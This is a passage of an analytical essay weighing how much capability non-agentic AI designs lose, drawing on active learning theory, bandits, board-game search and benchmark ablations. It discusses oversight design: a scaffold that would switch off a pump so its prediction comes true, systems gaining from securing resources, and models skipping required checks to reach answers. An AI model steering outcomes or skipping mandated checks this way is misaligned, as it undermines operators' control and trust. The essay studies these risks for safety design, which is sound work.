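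Dasgupta measures how favourable a problem is with a splitting index, ρ, which is roughly the fraction of rival pairs of hypotheses that a good test is guaranteed to break up, whatever its result. Any method needs at least about 1/ρ labels in the worst case. A general algorithm needs about d/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how varied the hypotheses are. The index is a half for the threshold and as small as the window for the narrow window.

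These results assume that every test gives the right answer. If each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, all ten answers in the halving procedure are right only 60% of the time. Running every test three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 93%. This requires 30 tests, still far fewer than 1,000.

A researcher can also save tests by deciding when to stop. Suppose a new drug helps either 50% of patients, like the old one, or 70%. A trial of fixed size needs a little over 60 patients for a 5% chance of error in each direction. In a sequential trial, researchers keep a running ratio that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after each success and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after each failure, and stop when it rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. This takes about 35 patients on average, although it can take more than the fixed trial. The saving is much smaller than in the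 threshold example.

### Where a fixed plan does nearly as well

Adapting, or choosing each measurement based on everything known so far, makes almost no difference for a large class of problems, although the survey *Approximation of Functions* (2026) remarks that it seems much cleverer in general. *On the power of adaption and randomization* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2024) discusses reconstructing an unknown function, such as the temperature along a pipe, from n linear measurements, such as weighted averages. It assumes that the possible functions form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible functions is also possible, and that the set is symmetric, so −f is possible whenever f is. Under these assumptions, adapting reduces the worst-case error of methods without randomness by at most a factor of two.

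The reason is that an adaptive method can make the same choices for all the hardest inputs. If two functions f and g give identical readings, then (f − g)/2 is also a possible function, and all its readings are zero. The all-zero case is therefore about as uncertain as any other. A method that sees only zeros always makes the same sequence of choices, which a researcher could have written down in advance.

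Both conditions on the set matter. The result does not cover the halving example because a mixture of two threshold functions is not a threshold function, so the set is not convex. Randomness also matters, since Krieg and colleagues report problems on which adaptive randomised methods beat fixed ones by a factor that grows in proportion to n. For approximation in convex sets that need not be symmetric, *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (2026) limits the combined gain from adapting, randomising and using nonlinear methods to a factor of 27n. This bound allows a substantial advantage, but not one that grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

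Planning under a budget is another case where adapting has limited value. Suppose a laboratory has ten weeks and two possible experiments, each worth one point. Experiment A takes two or eight weeks, with equal probability, and experiment B takes five. If the laboratory overruns, it loses all its points. Doing either experiment alone earns one point. Committing to both in advance earns two points or none, for an average of one. Starting with A, and adding B only if A took two weeks, earns an average of 1.5.

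This is a small version of the stochastic knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of uncertain size into a limited space. The adaptivity gap is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive policy's average value to the best fixed plan's. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, report that the gap is exactly 1.5 for two items and prove that it lies between 2 and 8.47 for any number of items. If an overrun loses only the item that did not fit, the gap is known to lie between 1.37 and 4. In that milder version, the laboratory can plan to do A and then B, which averages 1.5 points without any choice along the way.

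Barak and Talgam-Cohen also show that when an overrun loses everything, a single look at the space used so far can multiply the value of the best fixed plan by up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The benefit of adapting is also limited in submodular selection, where each new item adds less as the collection grows, as when sensors cover overlapping areas. If the items succeed or fail independently and the only limit is on their number, a plan fixed in advance can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best adaptive value.

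A constant factor can still matter, as it would to a laboratory that found half as many drugs, but unlike the advantage of halving, it does not grow with the size of the problem. The difference comes from how much one result reveals about the others. In the knapsack problem the sizes are independent, so the outcome of A shows how much time is left but nothing about B. In the halving example, each result eliminates half of the remaining possibilities.

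### Fifty tests for 10,000 compounds

The drug laboratory, with its 10,000 candidate compounds and money for fifty tests, could face any of these situations. If the compounds are unrelated and the aim is to find as many active ones as possible, it should test the fifty with the highest predicted chance of success. Results from the first ten tests would not change which forty to test next, so a non-agentic predictor loses nothing.

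Now suppose that the compounds come in fifty families of 200, that either every member of a family works or none does, and that five families work but we don't know which. Any fixed list of fifty compounds yields five active ones on average. An adaptive procedure tests one compound from each family until it finds an active one, which takes 8.5 tests on average, then uses the remaining tests on that family and finds about 42 active compounds in total. Real families are less uniform, but chemists expect similar molecules to behave similarly, so adaptive testing usually has some of this advantage in drug discovery.

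If one of 10,000 compounds works and its structure doesn't distinguish it from the others, fifty tests have a 0.5% chance of finding it, whatever order they are run in. Choosing each test based on earlier results again gives no advantage to either an agent or a tool. Once the laboratory has a working drug and wants the smallest effective dose, adapting does help, because each test can halve the range of doses left to search.

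Time limits what even an unrestricted agent can gain. If each test takes two weeks, running fifty in succession takes almost two years, while running them all in one batch takes two weeks. An agent with limited time would therefore also test in batches.

### Adapting without a goal in the world

Halving an interval and choosing experiments by expected information gain are both adaptive, but both follow fixed rules. The halving rule does not favour a high threshold over a low one, and it outputs only the next dose to try. The procedures for sequential trials and for families of compounds follow equally simple rules. Most of the mathematics that supports Gwern's claim about inference therefore shows the value of adapting, which does not require an agent.

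Gwern uses "action" more broadly, for any choice an algorithm makes about its data or computation, arguing that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. By this standard, an ordinary language model is already partly an agent because it uses attention. The boundary may well be gradual, but a designer can still distinguish a choice between two parts of an input from a choice between two emails to send, and can ban the second without losing the benefits of the first.

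Research on bandit problems separates learning from the pursuit of reward. In a bandit problem, a sampler tries several options one at a time without knowing their average payoffs. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial with seriously ill patients, where every patient who receives a poor treatment is a loss, with skin cream tests by a cosmetics company that cares only about which cream it sells afterwards.

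They prove that these aims conflict. Suppose a method guarantees that its total loss during n tests grows no faster than ε(n), up to a constant. Then, with three or more options whose success rates are all different and below 100%, some arrangement of the options makes the expected shortfall of its final recommendation at least

(Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best options and D is a constant. For standard reward-seeking methods, ε(n) is the logarithm of n, so the shortfall can shrink no faster than a power of n. If the company simply tests every cream equally often, the shortfall shrinks exponentially. A method that pursues reward rarely returns to an option that did badly at first, even if the bad start was chance.

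Gwern cites bandit research as evidence that adaptive methods are better at finding the best option. They often are. Bubeck and colleagues show that reward-seeking methods can also beat testing every option equally when the number of tests is small or moderate. But a fixed rule can adapt without seeking reward. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, a rule that works in phases and drops the worst-looking option after each. Its performance is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

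Some gains do require a goal in the world. Gwern recounts that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, and quotes a lead researcher as saying the new one could "lead the users toward a different state". No rule for gathering information would produce that gain, because it consists of changing what people do. A non-agentic design is partly meant to give up this gain.

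Fixed rules also fail when nobody can compute which test is best. Dasgupta calls the general algorithm "hopelessly intractable", even though it starts from a known set of hypotheses. In open-ended science, the right hypothesis may be one that nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues admit that their system has this problem even when it only searches among theories. They compare it to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would ensure that it considers them, but would not guarantee that it finds a better one. To search such a space efficiently, developers would probably train a network to choose where to look, and its goals would then depend on how they trained it.

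### Tool calls that reduce error

Bengio and colleagues assign search, simulation and code execution to the scaffold, in answer to the objection that competitive systems must do these things. A tool call must reduce the approximation error on the current query, and its result may enter the predictor only as information. The result must not train the predictor to steer the world through its calls. If a learned component selects the calls, its success should be measured by improvement in the training objective J, not by downstream effects.

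A calculator clearly satisfies this rule because it brings the answer closer to the posterior without changing the world. So does generating a short explanation to reduce uncertainty about one answer, as Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025. An experiment is harder to classify because it produces new data, which changes the posterior itself. To allow experiments, the designers would have to read "error" more broadly, as uncertainty about the outcome.

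On that reading, following the rule can lead a system to control the outcome. Suppose an operator asks whether a pump will fail this month, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.10. The expected squared error is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. An inspection has a 20% chance of finding a crack, which would raise the probability of failure to 0.42. Finding no crack would lower it to 0.02. Inspecting the pump therefore reduces the expected error to about 0.064. Switching the pump off reduces it to zero, so a scaffold that ranked its calls by expected error would switch it off.

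There is a simple way to tell these calls apart. Averaged over its possible results, a pure observation leaves the probability unchanged:

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.10.

Switching the pump off moves the average from 0.10 to 0. A scaffold could refuse any call that shifts the average, though Bengio and colleagues do not propose such a test. The test would need accurate predictions of what each call does, since even a question to an engineer might prompt a repair. It also would not cover effects on anything besides the pump, such as the cost of the inspection, so the guardrail would still have to check for harm.

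Limiting the score to the current query is equally important, because a system scored on one answer gains nothing from being in operation tomorrow. If its designers scored it on all future answers, it would gain from more computers, better instruments and a secure power supply, as it would with any other long-term goal. But laboratories often build an instrument because it will help with many later questions, and under the narrow rule people or explicit code would have to plan such investments. The rule seems safe when the system chooses calls from a fixed list, the calls have small effects, and the score covers one question. The system starts to pursue a goal once it can improve its score by changing the outcomes it predicts or by securing its own future resources.

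A learned selector also faces gaps in its training data. Bengio and colleagues note that the dataset contains records of past tool use, from which the predictor can learn what tools return. But records of competent people leave out the situations that competent people avoid. In Gwern's example, Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data tried them. Errors then compound. Suppose a selector makes a mistake on 1% of familiar steps, and its first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong. Over fifty steps it makes about 11 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 if it recovered each time. The usual remedy is to let the system practise and learn from its own mistakes. Consequence-invariant training rules this out for the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full tool-using system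 for later. This matters little for single questions, but the loss could be large for long chains of dependent steps.

### The price of human approval

Many non-agentic designs have a person approve each step, and the time this takes limits what faster AI can achieve. If review takes a share r of the original working time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

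times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If review takes 2 hours of a 10-hour job, then r = 0.2. Making the other 8 hours ten times faster speeds up the job by a factor of about 3.6, and no speed-up of those hours can bring the factor above 5. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, which can therefore never become more than twice as fast.

Checking only one job in ten would cut the average review to 0.2 hours and raise the limit to fifty, but the other nine would go ahead unchecked. For some tasks, it is better to approve several steps at once. If a researcher tests k evenly spaced doses in a batch, the interval that contains the threshold shrinks to 1/(k + 1) of its length. Suppose a person must approve each batch, and each approval takes as long as ten tests.

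| Approvals | Tests needed for one part in 1,000 | Total cost, counted in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,009 |
| 2 | 62 | 82 |
| 3 | 27 | 57 |
| 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 |

Three approvals cost the least here, and two achieve most of the saving. Barak and Talgam-Cohen make a similar point about AI agents, whose repeated follow-up questions and checks can quickly raise costs, often for little extra benefit. Requiring approval costs much more when the right next step depends on every previous result, as when a programmer traces a fault through unfamiliar code.

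Gwern also doubts that reviewers will remain useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games. This is good evidence that a weaker player eventually stops improving a stronger one's moves. It is weaker evidence about safety review, because the rules of chess define what counts as winning, while part of the job of reviewing a drug trial or a financial plan is to notice when the plan achieves the wrong thing.

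Human approval causes the delay, not the non-agentic predictor. Replacing the reviewer with a guardrail would remove most of the delay, but the system would then rely on the predictor to recognise harm.

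## Experiments that switch off search, tools or the choice of steps

Capability cost is the difference between two measurements, and the cleanest way to get it is to run the same model twice and change one thing. Researchers have done this with four components that people often lump together as agency:

- **Search** is code that examines many possible continuations before settling on one.
- **Tools** are programs that a model can call, for instance to run code or look up a document.
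- **The choice of steps** belongs either to the model or to a programmer who fixed the order beforehand.
- **Training on outcomes** is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which has shaped the weights before anyone asks the model a question.

An engineer can switch off search, tools or the choice of steps in a finished system. Removing training on outcomes requires training another model, which few experiments do. It matters which of the four an experiment removes, because a non-agentic design doesn't have to give up all of them. It can keep search and tools as long as explicit code controls them, so a large loss of capability from removing search does not count against the strategy.

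### Search in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, became superhuman at the board game Go by playing only against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its two parts. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability P for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses the network many times:

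1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average estimate found so far beyond a move, and U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where N counts how often the search has tried it.
2. On reaching a position that the search has not examined before, ask the network about it.
3. Update the averages for every move on the path.
4. Repeat, and finally favour the move that the search has tried most often.

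Suppose two moves have equal averages, and the network gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.1. The search tries the likelier move first. After four tries, that move's P/(1 + N) is 0.4/5 = 0.08, below the other's 0.1, so the search tries the other move.

Silver and colleagues also let the network play alone, always picking its most probable move. They compared the players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the games. The full program, given five seconds per move, reached 5,185, and the network alone reached 3,055. By extrapolation, the gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It was still a strong player, less than 100 points below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

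Tree search follows a fixed rule. None of its four steps is learned, and the network does not choose them. A non-agentic design can therefore benefit from tree search too, for example by using it to look for a proof or to show a person a few good moves. Go is unusually well suited to search, however, because its rules give the exact result of every move. A search over plans for a hospital would have to rely on a predictor's estimate of each plan, and picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. Tree search can also serve a goal, as it does in any chess program and in AlphaGo Zero, which uses it to find moves that win.

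The loss from removing search also depends on how much training the network has had. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. On the nine-by-nine board, he varied the size of the search from one position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training computation let him use about 15 times less computation during play without losing strength. Replacing a search of 225 positions with evaluating just one would therefore require roughly a hundred times as much training computation.

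Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training. He attributes the similar rates to the fact that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for all of them. Replacing search with more training looks unattractive for safety, because an engineer can read and limit the search code, while the extra training changes weights that nobody can read, and in Hex the goal of that training was to win.

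### Chess without a tree

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a chess network with 270 million weights that plays without a tree search. It estimates the value of the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, so it still looks one move ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives the network ratings of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs.

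*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists two programs that use search, Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3,444. Elo ratings are relative to the players in a pool, and these come from different pools than the network's 2,895, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much playing strength is lost without search. The network's own two ratings differ by 596 points, more than the apparent 549-point gap between it and Leela. The experiment shows that a network can beat nearly all human players without tree search, but it leaves the size of the loss in strength uncertain.

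These networks also learned from earlier searches. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes Chessformer as the strongest of the searchless networks, and it was trained to match how often a tree search had visited each move. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained the same way. Removing search during play therefore measures what a little more search adds to a network already trained on the results of a great deal of it. A predictor could learn the same things from a fixed dataset if someone had run the searches and recorded the results.

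Search seems to help more than one kind of evaluator. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds search to two evaluators of chess positions, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other a heuristic formula. Search strengthened both in repeated runs. When both used search, the reinforcement-learning version took on average only about 9% to 19% of the points against the heuristic version. However, the heuristic evolved together with the search code, so selection by results may have shaped it even without reinforcement learning.

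### A fixed workflow against the agents of 2024

Software engineering has no exact simulator and no short list of legal moves. In its standard test, SWE-bench, a system receives real problem reports from Python projects and must change the code to fix each problem. By 2024 most entrants were agents, which opened files, ran commands and decided what to do next, sometimes for 30 or 40 turns.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the agents were necessary. Their fixed workflow has three phases:

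1. The model sees a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones. Further calls narrow these down to functions and then to lines.
2. The model writes 40 candidate patches, ten for each of four guesses about where the fault lies.
3. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the fault. Ordinary code runs them along with the project's existing tests, discards the patches that do badly, and submits the most common of the rest.

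The model never chooses the next step. The workflow solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%), at $0.70 per problem. The paper compares this result with those of 26 agents, mostly using scores that their developers had published.

| System | Who chooses the steps | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve files, then answer once | Programmer | GPT-4 | 2.7% | $0.13 |
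| SWE-agent | Model | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 |
| SWE-agent | Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| Moatless | Model | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | Model | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not published |
| Agentless | Programmer | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| MentatBot | Model | GPT-4o | 38.0% | Not published |

Agentless beat every agent whose code was open, but several closed commercial agents did better, the best of which solved 43.0% of the problems. Agentless's lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 is four problems out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. Even systems that use the same model differ in their prompts, tools and number of attempts, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the choice of steps. It does refute the belief, common at the time, that competitive results required an agent.

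The score gap between the two fixed workflows in the table is larger than the gap between Agentless and most of the agents. With GPT-4, letting the model choose its steps raised the score from 2.7% to 18.0% compared with the cruder workflow, which reads a few files and answers once. Choosing such a crude workflow as the baseline can make agents look far superior.

Xia and colleagues also removed parts of their own system, which gives a cleaner measurement of what tools contribute. The workflow solves 77 problems if it runs no tests and submits the most common patch. Running the project's existing tests raises this to 81, and adding tests that the model wrote raises it to 96. The ability to run code therefore adds 19 solved problems, or 6.3 percentage points, in a system whose model makes no decisions about the procedure. The candidates included a correct patch for 126 problems, so a perfect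 selector would have solved that many. The tests fell short partly because many were poor. Of the 213 that reproduced a fault, only 94 passed once the correct repair was applied.

A workflow like this never learns from a failed repair, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) observes that such systems struggle when a problem needs several rounds of changes. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) sorts the entries in public rankings into groups that range from fixed execution without an agent to fully emergent autonomy. The rankings don't isolate the effect of autonomy, because the entries also differ in their underlying models.

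### Holding the model constant

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) comes close to the ideal comparison. It tests two systems that translate standard COBOL test programs, about 1,200 lines long on average, into Python. Banks and governments still use COBOL, which dates from 1959, but few programmers now know it. Both systems use the same models, prompts and tools. In one, code applies the edits, checks them and runs the tests in a fixed order. In the other, the model picks the tools and decides when to retry and when to stop.

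With three models, the fixed order produced a slightly higher share of test outputs that matched the original (for example, 96.9% against 96.4% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). But the share of runs in which the translated program passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points lower.

| Model | Complete success, fixed order | Complete success, model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 91.8% |
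| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 87.2% | 90.6% |

With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the fixed order of steps failed 90 times in 1,000 runs, compared with 63 when the model chose the steps. This lowered the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points but meant 43% more failures. However, the model used up to 3.5 times as many tokens when it chose the steps. On one group of programs, a successful translation cost over $140 that way and about $40 with the fixed order. A company using the fixed order could rerun failed translations and still pay less, as long as the failures varied from run to run and its tests caught them. Rerunning suits COBOL translation because a good test suite exists. Lwin and Kumar expect letting the model choose the steps to be more useful for work whose requirements are unclear.

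Results on office procedures are less uniform. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials on tasks such as classifying dangerous goods and handling customers' complaints. In one condition, the model received the whole written procedure and chose how to work through it. In the other, a server released one instruction at a time and waited for a report before releasing the next. The text of the procedure was the same, apart from some extra guidance with each step.

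Three capable models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy under the server's control. A small model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Part of the capable models' loss came from correct answers that they had reached by skipping required work. On one task, checking the identity of businesses, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came without enough of the required checks. Schabert and Peters therefore also use a stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if the run used at least half of the expected tools. By this measure, the small model gained 6.5 points, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 showed no clear change, and GLM 5 lost 2.9 points.

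A skipped check can be a saving or a fault, depending on the purpose. A bank must be able to show a regulator that the check took place, so a right answer reached by luck is of little use to it. Someone who only wants to know whether a parcel contains lithium batteries may be happy with the shortcut.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the four models, step-by-step delivery raised this stricter measure by 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic, where models had often abandoned the procedure. It lowered the measure by 21.6 points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on one version of detecting referral fraud, both of which follow a branching decision tree. This fits the theory of adaptive procedures, in which a fixed plan loses most when the right next step depends on earlier results. Even these losses might be avoidable without giving the model more freedom. Schabert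 and Peters suggest that the server could choose the next branch from the tools' outputs, still using a rule that people wrote.

A fixed order of steps can also lower scores when the procedure's author puts the steps in the wrong order. In one customer-service procedure from a pilot run, the model checked for cases needing escalation before it checked for cases that were already resolved, and it stopped at the first match. The fixed order scored 14 points below the free model. After an automatic editor swapped the two steps, the difference was four points. A model that sees only one step at a time will always repeat an author's mistake that a model with the whole procedure in view can sometimes compensate for.

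### What a fixed order costs to run

Other systems do not always achieve savings like those Lwin and Kumar report. In the office experiment, delivering the procedure step by step cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as handing it over whole, probably because the model had to deal with every step in a separate turn, while in the COBOL system ordinary code carried out most of the procedure and called the model only to write. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares ways of finding documents to answer a question and reports the more usual result, that the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much as the fixed pipeline. Neither approach was better overall, since the agent was better at rewording queries and the pipeline was better at picking out the most relevant documents.

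Adding fixed steps can also raise costs without improving results. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), one call to a strong model solved 90.2% of a set of programming tasks that each required writing a whole class (a bundle of related functions). A uniform pipeline of several calls cost about three times as much and scored 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When a cheaper model wrote the plan and did the final review, the score was 10.6 points below the uniform pipeline's. None of these systems contains an agent, so when a workflow scores poorly, the cause may be that workflow's design.

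Comparisons also depend on what the experimenter holds equal. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes budget-matched experiments from natural-execution experiments. The first give each system the same amount of computation to see which uses it best. The second let each system run as designed to see whether its accuracy justifies its cost. The definition of capability cost requires budget matching, but the COBOL and office experiments used natural execution. If an agent uses 3.5 times as many tokens as a fixed workflow and succeeds two points more often, the extra tokens may explain the difference. Giving the workflow the same token budget, for extra attempts, would show whether they do.

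Someone also has to write the workflow. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method for computer operations in which agents first solve a type of problem and software then extracts a fixed procedure from the records of their work. The agent stage uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per task, while the finished procedure may use none because it no longer calls a model. This makes fixed workflows attractive for routine work, but the method requires running an agent first. A laboratory that never allowed agents would have to pay people to work out the same procedure.

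*XFlow* (2026) restricts an agent only partly. The agent chooses most of its actions but must follow an executable protocol, which can enforce practices such as running the relevant tests. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a simple agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified without the protocol and 79.8% with it. The difference is 12 of the benchmark's 500 problems and could be due to chance, but it seems unlikely that the protocol greatly reduces performance. The result is encouraging for guardrails that require good procedure, but it isn't evidence about non-agentic systems, because the model still chose how to work through each problem.

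### Memory in place of autonomy

In newer tests, the largest differences sometimes come from a component that has little to do with who chooses the steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's scores in two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

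GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7% with the adapter. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 in the standard setup. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one.

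The model chose every move in both setups, so the 37-point gap measures the value of a better memory, not the value of letting a model act freely. The gap is relevant to Bengio and colleagues' requirement that their predictor be stateless. A stateless system that also lost its notes would presumably score below 62.7% on these games, though ARC Prize did not test one. Code around the model could recover some of the difference by pasting the record of earlier moves into each query, as the standard setup does with notes. It is unclear whether this could recover most of the difference without access to the model's hidden reasoning.

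Strands Agents, a vendor, reports a still larger gap in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in the vendor's own scaffold and 30.16% in the standard setup. The two setups use entirely different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show whether memory, tools or some other component produced the gain.

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. For a maze with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Running code was useful here, and much of the work was ordinary inference. A non-agentic system could in principle build the same model of the maze from recorded moves, but a person or an agent would first have to make those moves, including the ones that run into guards.

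### Choosing experiments without running them

Proponents of the Scientist AI want a non-agentic system most for research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. A model in the role of Researcher reads a problem in AI development, such as selecting data to train a language model, and describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always the agent Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then describes another experiment, and the process repeats until the Researcher has used 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours have passed.

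Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much experimental computation was needed to reach a given score. They recruited 24 experts, gave them the same Coder, and used the best attempt on each of eight tasks as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computation than the baseline by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The arrangement resembles Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution, because the Researcher can only describe what it wants done. To check whether this handicapped the Researcher, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the jobs separated and 0.80 with them combined, a ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate loss or gain is possible. Separating the jobs nearly doubled the running cost, from $101 to $190, because the models had to write and read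 descriptions and reports.

This is the best available evidence that a model can give up direct control of an experiment without getting much worse at research. It does not show that research can be done without agents, because the Coder is an agent and the Researcher pursues a high score through a long series of choices. A test of the non-agentic design would keep the Coder and replace the Researcher with a rule, such as ranking proposed experiments by expected information gain. Nobody has yet published that comparison on these tasks. The results for OpenAI's o1, a weaker model, give an indirect hint. It typically resorted to varying the settings of its first working solution, much as a simple rule might, and its multiplier was 0.07. But o1 is also less knowledgeable, so its score does not isolate the effect of choosing experiments this way.

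Another of their experiments is closer to a predictor's job. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from each run, and asked for the score each experiment would produce. They divided each error by the typical change from one result to the next. Predicting the same score as last time gives an average error of 0.608, and random variation in training makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have so far closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and if the trend continued, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. An accurate predictor would let a laboratory skip experiments whose results it could foresee, which would reduce the disadvantage of leaving the choice of steps to people.

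Feedback also matters. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the Researcher had to judge its own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be chance. Real research seldom comes with an automatic score, so every system in these experiments, agentic or not, would probably do worse at it than the benchmark suggests.

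*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), from the research group METR, covers a broader range of long tasks and reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The models work as agents, so calculating how much capability is lost without agency would also require a matching figure for non-agentic systems. If a fixed order of steps lowers a model's score by three points on a one-hour task, it may lower the score far more on a 27-hour task, which has many more occasions to change course. Neither the COBOL experiment nor the office experiment varied the length of the task.

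### Training on outcomes

| Component removed | Task | Measured loss | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Go, AlphaGo Zero | 2,130 Elo points | The loss where no exact simulator exists |
| Search | Hex | Made up by 10 times the training for each 15-fold cut in search | Whether the rate holds outside small board games |
| Tree search | Chess, Ruoss's network | No figure from a single rating pool | How strong the network would be without a search to imitate |
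| Tools (running tests) | Repairing software, 2024 | 6.3 points | The loss with current models |
| Choice of steps | Translating COBOL | 1.6 to 3.4 points of complete successes | Whether extra attempts would close the gap |
| Choice of steps | Office procedures | 2.5 to 4.7 points for capable models, none for a small one | How much is due to shorter instructions |
| Direct control of experiments | AI research | None measurable | The loss if a rule chose the experiments |
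| Memory of hidden reasoning | Unfamiliar games | 37 points | How far plain records could replace it |
| Training on outcomes | Go, imitation of human games | Self-play won within a day | The loss for language models |

Only one experiment in the table removes training on outcomes, the component that matters most to proposals like Bengio's. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network ever did and played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human games limited what imitation could learn, while self-play kept producing new games, 4.9 million in three days.

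The comparison changes both the objective and the data, which is hard to avoid because much of what reinforcement learning provides is new data. It also doesn't quite test the restriction that a non-agentic design imposes. Bengio and colleagues might allow a win on a simulated board as a reward, because it is closer to a correct proof than to a customer's approval.

In recent experiments on language models, the supposedly non-agentic version nearly always uses a model that has already been through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The COBOL workflow, for instance, stops GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from choosing its own steps, but keeps whatever the model learned when its developer rewarded it for working code. Such experiments measure how much capability is lost by restricting the scaffold, but not how much would be lost by using a model that never had this training.

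A full comparison would have four cells. The percentages here are invented:

| | Fixed workflow | Model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training on outcomes | 30% | 10% |
| Training on outcomes | 60% | 65% |

Published studies mostly compare the two cells in the bottom row, and with these invented numbers they would report a loss of five points. A developer who gave up both training on outcomes and the choice of steps would go from 65% to 30%, a loss of 35 points. If the developer could keep some of the training, such as rewards for correct proofs, the loss would be somewhere in between. Results can also go out of date as training changes. In the same example, the fixed workflow wins easily without training on outcomes. This may partly explain why Agentless did so well in 2024, when developers had done less to train models for long tasks, though models and scaffolds have also improved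 since then.

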